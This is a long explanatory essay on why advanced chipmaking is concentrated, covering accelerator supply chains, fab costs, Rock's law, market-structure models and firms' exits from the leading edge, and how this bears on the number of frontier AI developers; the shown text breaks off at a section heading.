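# Capital concentration in chipmaking and the number of frontier AI developers

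## What it takes to make a chip for frontier AI

Companies train the most capable AI models on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running such models. Only a handful of firms can make these chips, and a common argument in AI policy is that this limits how many companies can train a leading model. The argument is a chain of four claims. Entering advanced chipmaking costs more with each generation of the technology, so few makers remain. Those makers produce fewer chips than AI companies want to buy. The scarce chips go to a few developers. And because so few firms supply the chips, governments can control the development of AI through them. One can test each claim separately, and any of them could be false while the others hold. For example, two chipmakers could in principle produce more chips than AI companies want to buy, and scarce chips could still reach thirty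 developers.

### From a design to a training run

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because the companies behind it have disclosed a fair amount about its hardware. OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at a Texas site of its Stargate data-centre programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of accelerator that Nvidia sells, named after the graphics chips it descends from. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the generation as Grace Blackwell in a post on X that appears in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

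Nvidia designed the Blackwell GPU but owns no factory that could make it. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) calls this a "fabless" strategy (a fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers). This lets Nvidia avoid much of the cost and risk of running plants and put its own people on design.

Manufacturing starts at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The features can be smaller than a virus, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit and is cut into separate pieces called dies.

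Engineers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometres. The number once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that it is now only a label, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) puts Blackwell on TSMC's 4 nanometre process and Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, on 3 nanometres. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* groups the 4 nanometre processes with the 5 nanometre class. In 2026 the leading edge, meaning the newest generations in volume production, is the 3 and 2 nanometre classes, so the chips behind Astra were made on a slightly older process. Vera Rubin, which Nvidia (2026) began shipping in volume in the third quarter of the year, narrows that gap. The newest fabs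 therefore matter more for the accelerators of the next few years than for those already in data centres.

A logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, needs a steady supply of data. If the data arrive slowly, the arithmetic units stand idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that prevents this, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It is a stack of several memory dies that sits right beside the processor.

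The logic dies and memory are joined in a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS, which places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon called an interposer. The interposer carries the wiring between them, and the whole assembly sits on a substrate supplied by firms such as Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that packaging now affects a chip's bandwidth and power use, as well as the number of usable products, since one package contains several expensive dies.

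Every GPU needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one sets the output. A Blackwell GPU takes two logic dies and eight memory stacks. With D good dies, packaging capacity for P units and M memory stacks, the number of GPUs is

$$\min(D/2,\; P,\; M/8).$$

If each GPU needs two dies and eight memory stacks, an industry with 2,000 dies, 6,400 stacks, and capacity to package 1,000 units can finish 800 GPUs, with 400 dies left over. A new logic fab would not increase output, because memory is the limit. This complicates the argument, which starts from the cost of entering chipmaking and tends to focus on logic fabs. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and its overview of AI chips identifies memory as perhaps the tightest constraint by late 2025. High entry costs can explain why few companies perform a given step, but they don't by themselves explain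 which step runs short.

Even with spare capacity at every step, an order for new chips would take about three or four months to fill. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts logic die fabrication roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before, though another Epoch AI data set assumes 12 weeks for the dies.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron then assemble the GPUs into servers. One Grace Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks. The racks need a building with power and cooling, which involves more companies. According to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, Oracle oversees construction of Stargate's American sites, and Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank finance them. The sites include eight data centres in Abilene, Texas.

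OpenAI's own work on the hardware begins only at this point. Its software spreads the model and the training data across the GPUs, which compute in parallel and exchange results over a fast network. At each step they slightly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. A large run takes weeks, and the final weights are the trained model.

### Who designs and who manufactures

Intel follows the industry's older model, designing processors and making them in its own fabs. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs chips and has a foundry make them. Samsung makes memory, designs its own chips, and runs a foundry business whose customers include Nvidia.

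Companies with no chipmaking history could enter the accelerator business because they could design chips and have another company manufacture them. Google designs accelerators called TPUs with its long-standing partner, the chip company Broadcom. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium accelerator with support from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, as Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its chip data. Both use TSMC to manufacture their chips, as do Nvidia and its rival AMD. A new chip designer therefore gives AI developers an alternative to Nvidia but does not add another manufacturer, and it competes with existing designers for the same wafers, memory and packaging. As a result, the supply of accelerators is much more concentrated than the number of brands suggests.

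### Why training takes so many recent chips

Developers buy accelerators in these quantities because more compute, the computing capacity that goes into a model, has reliably produced better models. Researchers have measured the relationship in what they call scaling laws. A model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the compute that went into training it:

$$L = k\,C^{-a},$$

where L is the error, C the compute, and k and a are constants that depend on the type of model. The exponent a is small. If it is 0.05, about what early work on language models found, then cutting the error by a tenth takes around eight times the compute. Steady improvement on this curve calls for multiplying the compute again and again. The curve describes error in predicting text, though, and Sastry and colleagues caution that it is a less reliable guide to how well a model does at any particular task.

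Faster chips explain only part of the growth in the compute behind notable AI systems. That compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, or roughly quadrupled each year, Sastry and colleagues report. Epoch AI finds that the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold per year since 2015. The remaining factor of 2.5 per year comes mostly from using more chips, and to some extent from running them longer or more efficiently. Astra was the first model that OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, its president Greg Brockman told the newsletter Stratechery, and PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 online next.

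A developer who cannot get new chips can, up to a point, make do with a larger number of old ones. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.2, which it trained and ran on a mix of Nvidia's Blackwell systems and the older Hopper generation. Its successor, GPT-5.3 Codex, ran entirely on Blackwell systems, according to Nvidia. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Models are published some time after training, so a chip's working life at the frontier is a bit shorter.

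Old chips are a poor bargain because they need more power, space and networking to do the same work. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, by Epoch AI's figures. A data centre with a fixed power supply would do about a third as much work with A100s as with B200s, even if the A100s were free. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin can train a model with a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell needs. This is probably a favourable case, but if the figure is right, a developer with Blackwell chips must house, connect and keep running four GPUs for each one used by a rival with Vera Rubin. Larger clusters also have more traffic between chips and more parts that can fail during a training run.

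Chip designers have achieved these gains through better architectures, more transistors per chip, and less precise arithmetic. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, but common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. If Epoch AI is right that there is little room to go lower, future gains will depend more on architecture and transistor density. Density comes from new manufacturing nodes, so access to the newest manufacturing would then matter more to AI than it has so far. Still, the evidence on older chips supports a weaker claim than people usually make, namely that a developer without the latest generation first faces higher costs and slower training, and drops out only if it can no longer bear them.

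### Owning chips, renting them and training a model

A company that wants to use accelerators must own them or rent time on them from a cloud provider. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies the size of Google, Amazon and Meta owned their compute, while most AI developers rented it. Developers outside China rented mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are hyperscalers (very large data-centre owners). Most major developers of large models were either subsidiaries of these three companies or had compute partnerships with them.

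Google designs accelerators, owns data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own Gemini models, while Oracle provides data centres where other companies train theirs. Owning many chips is also poor evidence that a company trains models, because most AI compute goes to inference, the running of finished models for users. Sastry and colleagues cite an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. Inference also makes it harder to be a developer, because a company that has trained a popular model needs a second, often larger, supply of chips to serve it.

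A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. Companies that only host models or adapt someone else's do not qualify. The word "near" leaves much room for dispute. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a data set with 164 "frontier models" from 2025 alone, and on a reading that broad, the number of frontier developers cannot be very small. The criterion still has to be capability. Defining frontier developers by how many chips they use would be just as unhelpful as the broad reading, because it would make the claim that chip supply limits their number true by definition.

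The difference between holding chips and using them also matters to governments, because whoever holds an accelerator can cut off anyone who rents it. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for regulating AI through compute on such physical facts. A chip that one developer is using is unavailable to another, unlike a published algorithm, which anyone can copy. Officials can count chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Because there are few suppliers, a rule that binds a handful of companies affects almost everyone who trains a large model. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, and that control over compute could concentrate power.

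### Measuring how few suppliers there are

"Few" is a vague word, and economists usually replace it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares. For three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent,

$$50^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 = 2{,}500 + 900 + 400 = 3{,}800.$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. United States agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. If three firms held 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market and the two smaller ones merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 1,200 points, to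 5,000.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the example, the result is about 2.6, fewer than the actual three firms because the largest has half the market.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a share. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) weights companies by their number of business relationships and finds the equivalent of about 28 equal AI model providers. Weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration, as the paper acknowledges. A high score also doesn't prove that a firm can dictate terms. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also rise because efficient firms win customers from weaker ones, so the reason for the rise has to be examined in each market.

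## Why each generation of chip factory costs more to enter

The price of a factory, though the usual explanation, only partly explains why chipmaking is concentrated. A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, its successor will cost more, and each increase leaves fewer firms able to pay. But a newcomer has to pay for much more than the fab, and even a huge entry cost doesn't keep firms out if the market is large enough. The cost therefore has to be compared with the size of the market, which the AI boom is enlarging very quickly.

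### Rock's law and the record of fab prices

Rock's law holds that the cost of a new fab doubles about every four years. It is named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped set up Intel and sat on its board. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder behind the better-known law about transistor counts, credited Rock with it, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. The blog's date for this, around 1965, is probably too early because Intel was not founded until 1968.

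Accounts differ on what doubles. Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, applies the law to the cost of semiconductor tools. *The price of independence*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, applies it to the cost of fitting out a whole fab, and reports that Rock observed a rise from $12,000 in the late 1960s to $12 million in the late 1990s. Those sums are far too small for a factory and look like the price of a single machine. *From Moore’s Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts the cost of a fab at a few million dollars in the late 1960s and in the low billions in the early 2000s.

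Figures for what a whole fab cost in a given year are rough. The most complete series comes from two pages of an online book about fabs, *Logarithmic curves* and *The Fab visualizations*. The doubling times below use their figures and treat "early 1970s" as 1971 and "early 1990s" as 1992.

| Period | Cost of a new fab | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1980 | $4 million to $200 million | 1.6 years |
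| 1980 to 1992 | $200 million to $1 billion | 5.2 years |
| 1992 to 2002 | $1 billion to $2 billion | 10 years |
| 2002 to 2011 | $2 billion to $5 billion | 6.8 years |
| 2011 to 2025 | $5 billion to $28 billion | 5.6 years |
| 1971 to 2025 | $4 million to $28 billion | 4.2 years |

Since 1980 the cost of a new fab has doubled about every six years, slower than the law's four. The law fits the whole period very well almost entirely because costs rose faster in the 1970s. Had the cost doubled every four years from 2002, a new fab in 2025 would have cost around $108 billion.

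The figures are also inconsistent. According to *The Fab visualizations*, Moore told a conference in 1995 that a state-of-the-art fab would cost over $2 billion that year and about $3 billion by the end of the decade, but *Logarithmic curves* gives a price of $2 billion for 2002. Fabs differ in size, and none of these prices is adjusted for capacity or, apparently, for inflation. In the 1995 paper itself, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore joked that people now used "Moore's law" for almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on semi-log paper. Rock's law deserves the same suspicion. Fab prices have certainly risen exponentially, at something like 12 percent a year since 1980, but the law's four-year doubling time is no basis for a forecast.

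### What the money buys

Buildings and cleanrooms made up 35 percent of the capital spending that TSMC's board approved in the year to August 2026, down from an average of 47 percent in 2024 and 2025. These figures come from a partial breakdown by Bank of America, which 謝 (2026) reports in *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*. At those shares, a $20 billion fab would need $7 billion to $9.4 billion for the building and cleanrooms, and most of the remaining $10.6 billion to $13 billion would go to tools. This estimate is rough because the approvals cover the whole company and the building share falls whenever TSMC shifts from constructing fabs to equipping them, which is how the bank explains the recent drop.

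The best-known tools are EUV lithography scanners, which cost around $200 million each and print one layer on one wafer about every 30 seconds, according to IET. Suppose a fab makes 600,000 wafers a year and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, for a total of 12 million exposures. A scanner running 80 percent of the time would manage about 840,000 a year, so the fab would need 14 or 15 scanners. They would cost a little under $3 billion, or about a seventh of the fab's price. Most of the tool budget therefore goes to the other machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure each layer.

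The next generation of scanner, called high-NA, costs over $400 million, according to ICLE. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October 2026 that the company would wait until 2030 to start using high-NA, when the technology would be nearly mature and its cost would suit volume production. A leading chipmaker can evidently hold back some of the increase in cost, so the pace of that increase does not depend on physics alone.

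A newcomer must also develop a manufacturing process, which takes longer than constructing the building. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new node, building capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, and that there were "no shortcuts". Wei gave the example of A14, the node after 2 nanometres, which should enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. TSMC's own schedule supports the claim, though Wei, as head of the leading firm, has an obvious interest in making it.

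Revenue then arrives slowly. TSMC's 2 nanometre process entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025. It made up 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. TSMC expected increasing 2 nanometre production to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. On third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, that would be $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion less gross profit, even though TSMC already has customers, trained staff and a working process from the previous generation.

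TSMC spent $6.4 billion on research in 2024, according to ICLE. Suppose an entrant needed only half that much a year for five years. It would spend $16 billion on research and $20 billion on a fab, or $36 billion in all, before selling many wafers. If the average dollar were spent three years before revenue came in, and investors wanted a 10 percent annual return, the project would have to earn back about $48 billion. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the price of the fab alone understates the cost of entry.

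Much of this spending is a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Research on a failed process is worth little to anyone else. Tools keep more of their value, and TSMC has been converting 5 nanometre tools to make 3 nanometre wafers. This favours incumbents, because a newcomer has no older tools to convert.

### One fab and the cost of staying in the race

TSMC spends enough each year to build several fabs. Its capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). In July 2026 the company raised its budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it kept that range in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). About 70 to 80 percent of the budget is for advanced processes, about 10 percent for specialty technologies, and the remaining 10 to 20 percent for advanced packaging, testing, mask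 making and other items.

TSMC has given no figure for its 2027 capital spending, saying only that spending over 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the roughly $100 billion it spent in the previous three years. Analysts have kept raising their forecasts. In October, the average forecast for 2027 in Bloomberg's survey was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, 张 reports. By 12 November, the consensus was about $80 billion and Bank of America was forecasting $83 billion, with a possible range of $80 billion to $90 billion, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. On 10 November, TSMC's board had approved a capital budget of about $40.9 billion at a single meeting, as much as the company spent in all of 2025. The budget includes 2027 capital spending for research, according to 钛媒体's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张*. The board approves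 such budgets before the company orders the tools, so the cash is spent later.

Most of the $60 billion a year buys capacity for customers TSMC already has, so the figure overstates the cost of entry. A firm with a tenth of the customers would need far less capacity. The spending also isn't unusual relative to sales. TSMC's reported results and its fourth-quarter forecast imply revenue of about $176 billion in 2026, so the middle of the budget range is about 35 percent of sales. ICLE puts the ratio at 30 to 50 percent since 2009.

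A small firm cannot scale down the research or the first efficient fab, and it has to pay for both again at the next node. An entrant also needs outside investors who will wait most of a decade, while TSMC pays for the next generation out of sales of the current one. In 2025, TSMC's operations generated 2.3 trillion Taiwan dollars of cash, and its capital spending was 1.3 trillion.

### Why a small producer pays more per wafer

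Take a $20 billion fab that its owner writes off over five years, so that $4 billion of depreciation falls on each year's output. If the fab makes 600,000 wafers a year, each wafer carries about $6,700. At half load the same $4 billion falls on 300,000 wafers, and each carries about $13,300. (Buildings last longer than tools. With $7 billion of the price written off over 20 years instead, the full-load figure would be about $4,900, and it would still double at half load.)

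The cost of research makes the disadvantage worse. Suppose a firm must spend $3 billion a year to keep a process at the leading edge, however many wafers it makes.

| Producer | Wafers a year | Depreciation per wafer | Research per wafer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fab, full | 600,000 | $6,700 | $5,000 | $11,700 |
| One fab, half full | 300,000 | $13,300 | $10,000 | $23,300 |
| Five fabs, full | 3,000,000 | $6,700 | $1,000 | $7,700 |

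The one-fab firm's costs are about 50% higher than its larger rival's, even when every machine is in use. That comparison excludes materials, power and labour, which add to every firm's costs and so narrow the gap in percentage terms.

A producer's minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which its unit cost is close to the lowest attainable. One fab running at full capacity is enough to bring down depreciation per wafer, because a second fab adds its own depreciation. Bringing down research cost per wafer takes much more output. To get it below a tenth of depreciation per wafer, the firm in this example would have to make 4.5 million wafers a year, the output of seven or eight fabs. The minimum efficient scale depends on the assumed research budget and on what counts as "close", but it is well above the output of a single fab.

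TSMC's plant in Arizona shows how much output matters to profit. 謝 reports that Bank of America estimates the plant's net margin, excluding subsidies, rose from minus 90 percent in 2025 to about 38 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while its sales more than doubled from a year earlier. Higher output is surely not the whole reason, since yields and prices may have improved too. The plant also had a parent company with customers waiting, an advantage that no newcomer has.

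An entrant has to fill its fab with other companies' designs, and bringing a design to a new fab is expensive for the customer. *Logarithmic curves* puts the average cost of designing a chip at $416 million for 5 nanometres, $590 million for 3 and an estimated $725 million for 2. Moving a design between foundries should cost less than starting over, but it still requires test chips and a lot of engineering time. Wei told analysts that a customer can't switch foundries as easily as a shopper can go to another store for milk.

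The owner must also guess the factory's load years ahead. Wei said that each customer honestly reports the chips it expects to need, but that the total is "not a truth" because every chief executive is aggressive. TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' customers' data centres before it builds. A newcomer would make the same guess with less information, and in the example above a wrong guess doubles its costs.

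### Learning and yield

Some of what a chipmaker needs comes only from making chips. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. If defects fall at random, the expected yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD},$$

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the number of defects per square centimetre. Take a new process with D = 0.3. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre would yield 74 percent, but an AI accelerator die of 8 square centimetres only 9 percent. When experience brings D down to 0.1, the phone chip reaches 90 percent and the accelerator 45 percent. The same wafer now gives five times as many good accelerators. Real yields are better than this, because designers add spare circuits and sell partly defective dies as slower models. Even so, a foundry with an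 immature process can make small chips long before it can make large accelerators at a bearable price. For AI the entry barrier is therefore higher than the price of a fab suggests.

Economists describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve, on which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) even recast Moore's law in these terms. The standard measurements for chips come from Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), which followed individual makers of memory chips through seven product generations between 1974 and 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20 percent.

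They also found that firms learn from each other, though a firm learned only a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own. This makes the leader's cost advantage much smaller. Suppose a leader has made 800,000 wafers and a follower 100,000. With no learning between firms, the leader is three doublings ahead and the follower's unit cost is nearly twice as high (1/0.8³ = 1.95). If each firm also gets a third of the other's experience, the leader has the equivalent of 833,000 wafers and the follower 367,000, so the follower's unit cost is only about 30 percent higher.

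Irwin and Klenow also found that experience carried over from one generation to the next in only two of the seven cases, and weakly, which favours newcomers. If that still holds, established firms have a smaller lead at the start of each node. ICLE similarly argues that past leaders can fall behind at any node and laggards can overtake them. But the measurements are more than thirty years old and come from memory, where each maker produced huge numbers of nearly identical chips. At today's leading edge, each process builds on the last. TSMC describes A14 as its second generation of nanosheet transistors, after 2 nanometres, and a firm that skipped the first generation would have to learn both. Experience probably carries over more at the leading edge than it did in memory, though nobody has measured it as carefully.

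### Market size and the number of firms

The standard answer to how many chipmakers a market can support comes from the economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). The simplest version depends on the total that customers spend, S, and the cost a firm must sink to enter, F. Both must cover the same period, such as the life of one node.

Suppose that customers spend S whatever the price, and that N identical firms compete in the way economists call Cournot competition, where each chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce. In equilibrium each firm's margin over its running costs is then 1/N of the price. Each firm sells S/N, so it earns S/N² towards its entry cost. New firms come in as long as that covers F, which gives

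$$N = \sqrt{S/F}.$$

If market size S is 16 times the entry cost F, the market supports four firms. If F rises fourfold while S stays the same, S/F falls to 4 and only two firms can survive. The number of firms is the square root of S/F because entry reduces profits by both dividing the customers among more firms and pushing down the price. So a market has to grow fourfold to support twice as many firms.

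The formula can be checked against historical figures. ICLE reports that combined research and capital spending by US semiconductor firms grew from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024 and stayed at around 30 percent of their sales, so sales must also have grown roughly fourfold. The price of a fab rose fourteenfold between 2002 and 2025. S/F therefore fell by a factor of a little over three, and the number of firms should have fallen by nearly half under the formula. This estimate is crude because the sales figures include firms that own no fabs and leave out TSMC and Samsung. The number of leading-edge chipmakers did fall, but by much more than the formula implies.

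Sutton's main contribution helps explain the difference by distinguishing industries where F is more or less fixed by the cost of a plant of efficient size from those where firms choose F. In the second kind, firms can spend more on research or advertising to make a better product and take customers from their rivals. Those customers are worth more in a larger market, so each firm is willing to spend more, and F rises with S. Suppose S quadruples from the starting point of 16. If F stays fixed, the market has room for eight firms. If competition drives F up fourfold too, the market has room for the same four as before, and if F rises sixfold, for three.

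Sutton tested this on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated where firms advertised little, but where firms advertised heavily, concentration stayed above a floor however large the market became. *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) extended the argument to research spending, but found that the escalation works only if better products win customers from the whole market. If buyers split into groups with separate needs, a firm can survive by serving one group without matching the leader's spending.

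Chipmaking partly meets the condition. TSMC earned about two thirds of its second-quarter wafer revenue from its 3 and 5 nanometre nodes, and 23 percent from nodes older than 7 nanometres. Buyers of car chips and sensors have little use for the most advanced processes, and many more firms survive by serving them. Buyers of AI accelerators and high-end phone chips want the best process available because it determines how much computing they get for a given amount of power. Sutton's second case fits that part of the market well, and the leaders there have to keep spending.

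### Whether the AI boom makes room for more chipmakers

AI is now quickly enlarging the market, S. TSMC expects its 2026 revenue to grow by about 44 percent in US dollars. If the entry cost, F, had stayed the same, a market with room for four firms would now have room for 4.8, and one with room for two would have room for 2.4. Even under the version of the theory more favorable to entry, a year of such growth does not make room for one more firm. Going from two firms to three requires a market 2.25 times as large, which would take about two years of 44 percent growth with no increase in entry costs.

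It is harder to tell whether entry costs are growing as fast as the market. TSMC's capital spending is set to rise by about half in 2026, slightly faster than its revenue, but much of that is ordinary expansion. Its operating expenses are a better guide because they include the research budget and exclude the fabs. They rose 22 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026, from about $3.0 billion to $3.6 billion, while revenue grew 30 percent. This suggests that the market has lately been growing a little faster than the fixed costs, which would make some room for other companies. But three quarters is a short period, and research funded by AI revenue may take years to lead to a more expensive node.

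The shortage of chips is a better argument for entry. In Sutton's account, quality matters so much because customers can leave a worse supplier for the best one, but they can't do that when the best one has sold out. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, and says that its capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. Chip designers who would normally insist on TSMC may accept a second-best process if wafers are available. High margins also make entry attractive, and TSMC kept 66 percent of its third-quarter revenue as gross profit. In the simple model, where the margin is 1/N, that corresponds to a market with about one and a half firms.

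TSMC is trying to keep that opening small. It has nearly 20 plants under construction, 张 reports, and expects its yearly capacity for 2 nanometre wafers to more than double in 2027. Wei said in October that the company did not intend to leave business to others. He has also ruled out sudden, very large price increases, saying customers would not survive them. That may be his real reason, but limiting price increases also makes entry less attractive than it would otherwise be during a shortage. Equipment is scarce too, so a newcomer would have to compete with TSMC for tools before it could seek customers.

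Samsung and Intel can use the opening more easily than a new firm because they have already spent much of what advanced manufacturing costs. Their expansion would give AI companies more places to buy from without increasing the number of chipmakers. Brand-new projects such as Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, must pay the full cost. Wei expects demand to be very strong until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip on the way, but a firm that started from nothing in late 2026 and took the usual five to seven years would not reach volume production until sometime between 2031 and 2033.

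## How chipmakers left the leading edge

In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can. Most of the others fell back on older processes, merged, or gave up their fabs and paid a foundry to make their designs; few failed outright. Several explained their decisions at the time, so their reasons can be compared with what happened later.

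### Counting the firms

The available counts of leading-edge chipmakers use different criteria. WikiChip's *Technology Node* lists the companies with a logic fab at each node, including some that reached the node years late. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, count the firms that had a leading-edge fab at a given date. Jones (2018), in *Leading Edge Logic Comparison*, names the companies "driving" the leading edge that year. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* counts the companies still competing.

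| Node or date | Firms | Source | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 130 nm | 27 | WikiChip | Logic fab at the node, late arrivals included |
| 2002–2003 | 25 | Thompson and Spanuth | Leading-edge fab at the time |
| 90 nm | 19 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
| 65 nm | 14 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
| 45 nm | 14 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
| 32 and 28 nm | 10 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
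| 22 and 20 nm | 6 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
| 14 and 12 nm | 6 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
| 2014–2016 | 4 | Thompson and Spanuth | Leading-edge fab at the time |
| 10 nm | 3 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
| Early 2018 | 4 | Jones | Companies driving the leading edge |
| 7 nm | 4 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included; GlobalFoundries, which cancelled its process, removed |
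| 5 nm | 4 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
| 3 nm | 3 | WikiChip | Late arrivals included |
| Today | 3 | Yole Group | Active competitors in advanced logic |

The counts differ partly because some companies arrived late. WikiChip's 27 companies include HLMC, a Shanghai company founded in 2010, and both Cypress and SkyWater, although SkyWater bought its fab from Cypress in 2017. At 14 nanometres, UMC and China's SMIC started production after the years that Thompson and Spanuth cover, which explains the gap between six and four. The dip at 10 nanometres means little, because GlobalFoundries skipped that node and went straight to work on 7.

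Some of the firms that disappear from the list merged with others. Hitachi and Mitsubishi, for instance, combined their logic businesses into Renesas in 2003. Some of the remaining firms developed processes together. IBM, GlobalFoundries, Samsung and STMicroelectronics did so for years, as Chip History points out, so a count of firms overstates the number of separate efforts.

*Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026) reports that SMIC is delivering 7 and 5 nanometre chips to Chinese chip designers, which would make it a fourth advanced producer, though not one at 3 or 2 nanometres. Node names are also only a rough guide. Intel's 10 nanometre process roughly matches TSMC's 7, according to Wong and Plummer (2023) in *Silicon Triangle*, and the OECD found that two fab databases and Samsung's own website disagree about which nodes Samsung's foundry runs. Any single count of leading-edge chipmakers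 could therefore be off by one or two, but the fall from about 25 to three is much too large for that to matter.

### AMD and IBM hand over their fabs

AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors, lost $3.4 billion in 2007 and had about $5 billion of debt, much of it from buying the graphics chip company ATI. In October 2008 it announced that it would move its fabs into a joint company with an Abu Dhabi state fund. The fund paid AMD $700 million, put $1.4 billion into the new company, and promised between $3.6 billion and $6 billion more over five years. The new company, soon named GlobalFoundries, also took over about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt. AMD said it could now concentrate on design while an investor with more money paid for the factories.

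AMD had to contend with Intel's rebates as well as high fab costs. In the early 2000s, AMD was winning customers with the first 64-bit version of the standard PC processor. American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* recounts that Intel responded with large rebates to PC makers that used only Intel processors. Intel later paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle an antitrust suit. Nobody knows how many sales AMD lost to the rebates, but every lost sale left it with fewer wafers over which to spread the cost of a fab.

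IBM's exit looks the most unusual because the seller paid the buyer. In October 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion over three years to take its chip plants, along with many of its engineers and patents. The business had lost about $700 million in 2013 on sales of about $1.4 billion, so the payment equalled roughly two years of losses. In return, GlobalFoundries promised to supply IBM's server processors for ten years. IBM said it wanted to focus on basic chip research and its computer systems, and it kept a $3 billion research programme. In a 1995 article quoted by EmbeddedRelated, *The Economist* had predicted that smaller firms would be the first to give up as fabs became more expensive. IBM was one of the world's largest technology companies, but its small chip output mattered more than its financial resources.

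### GlobalFoundries and UMC stop

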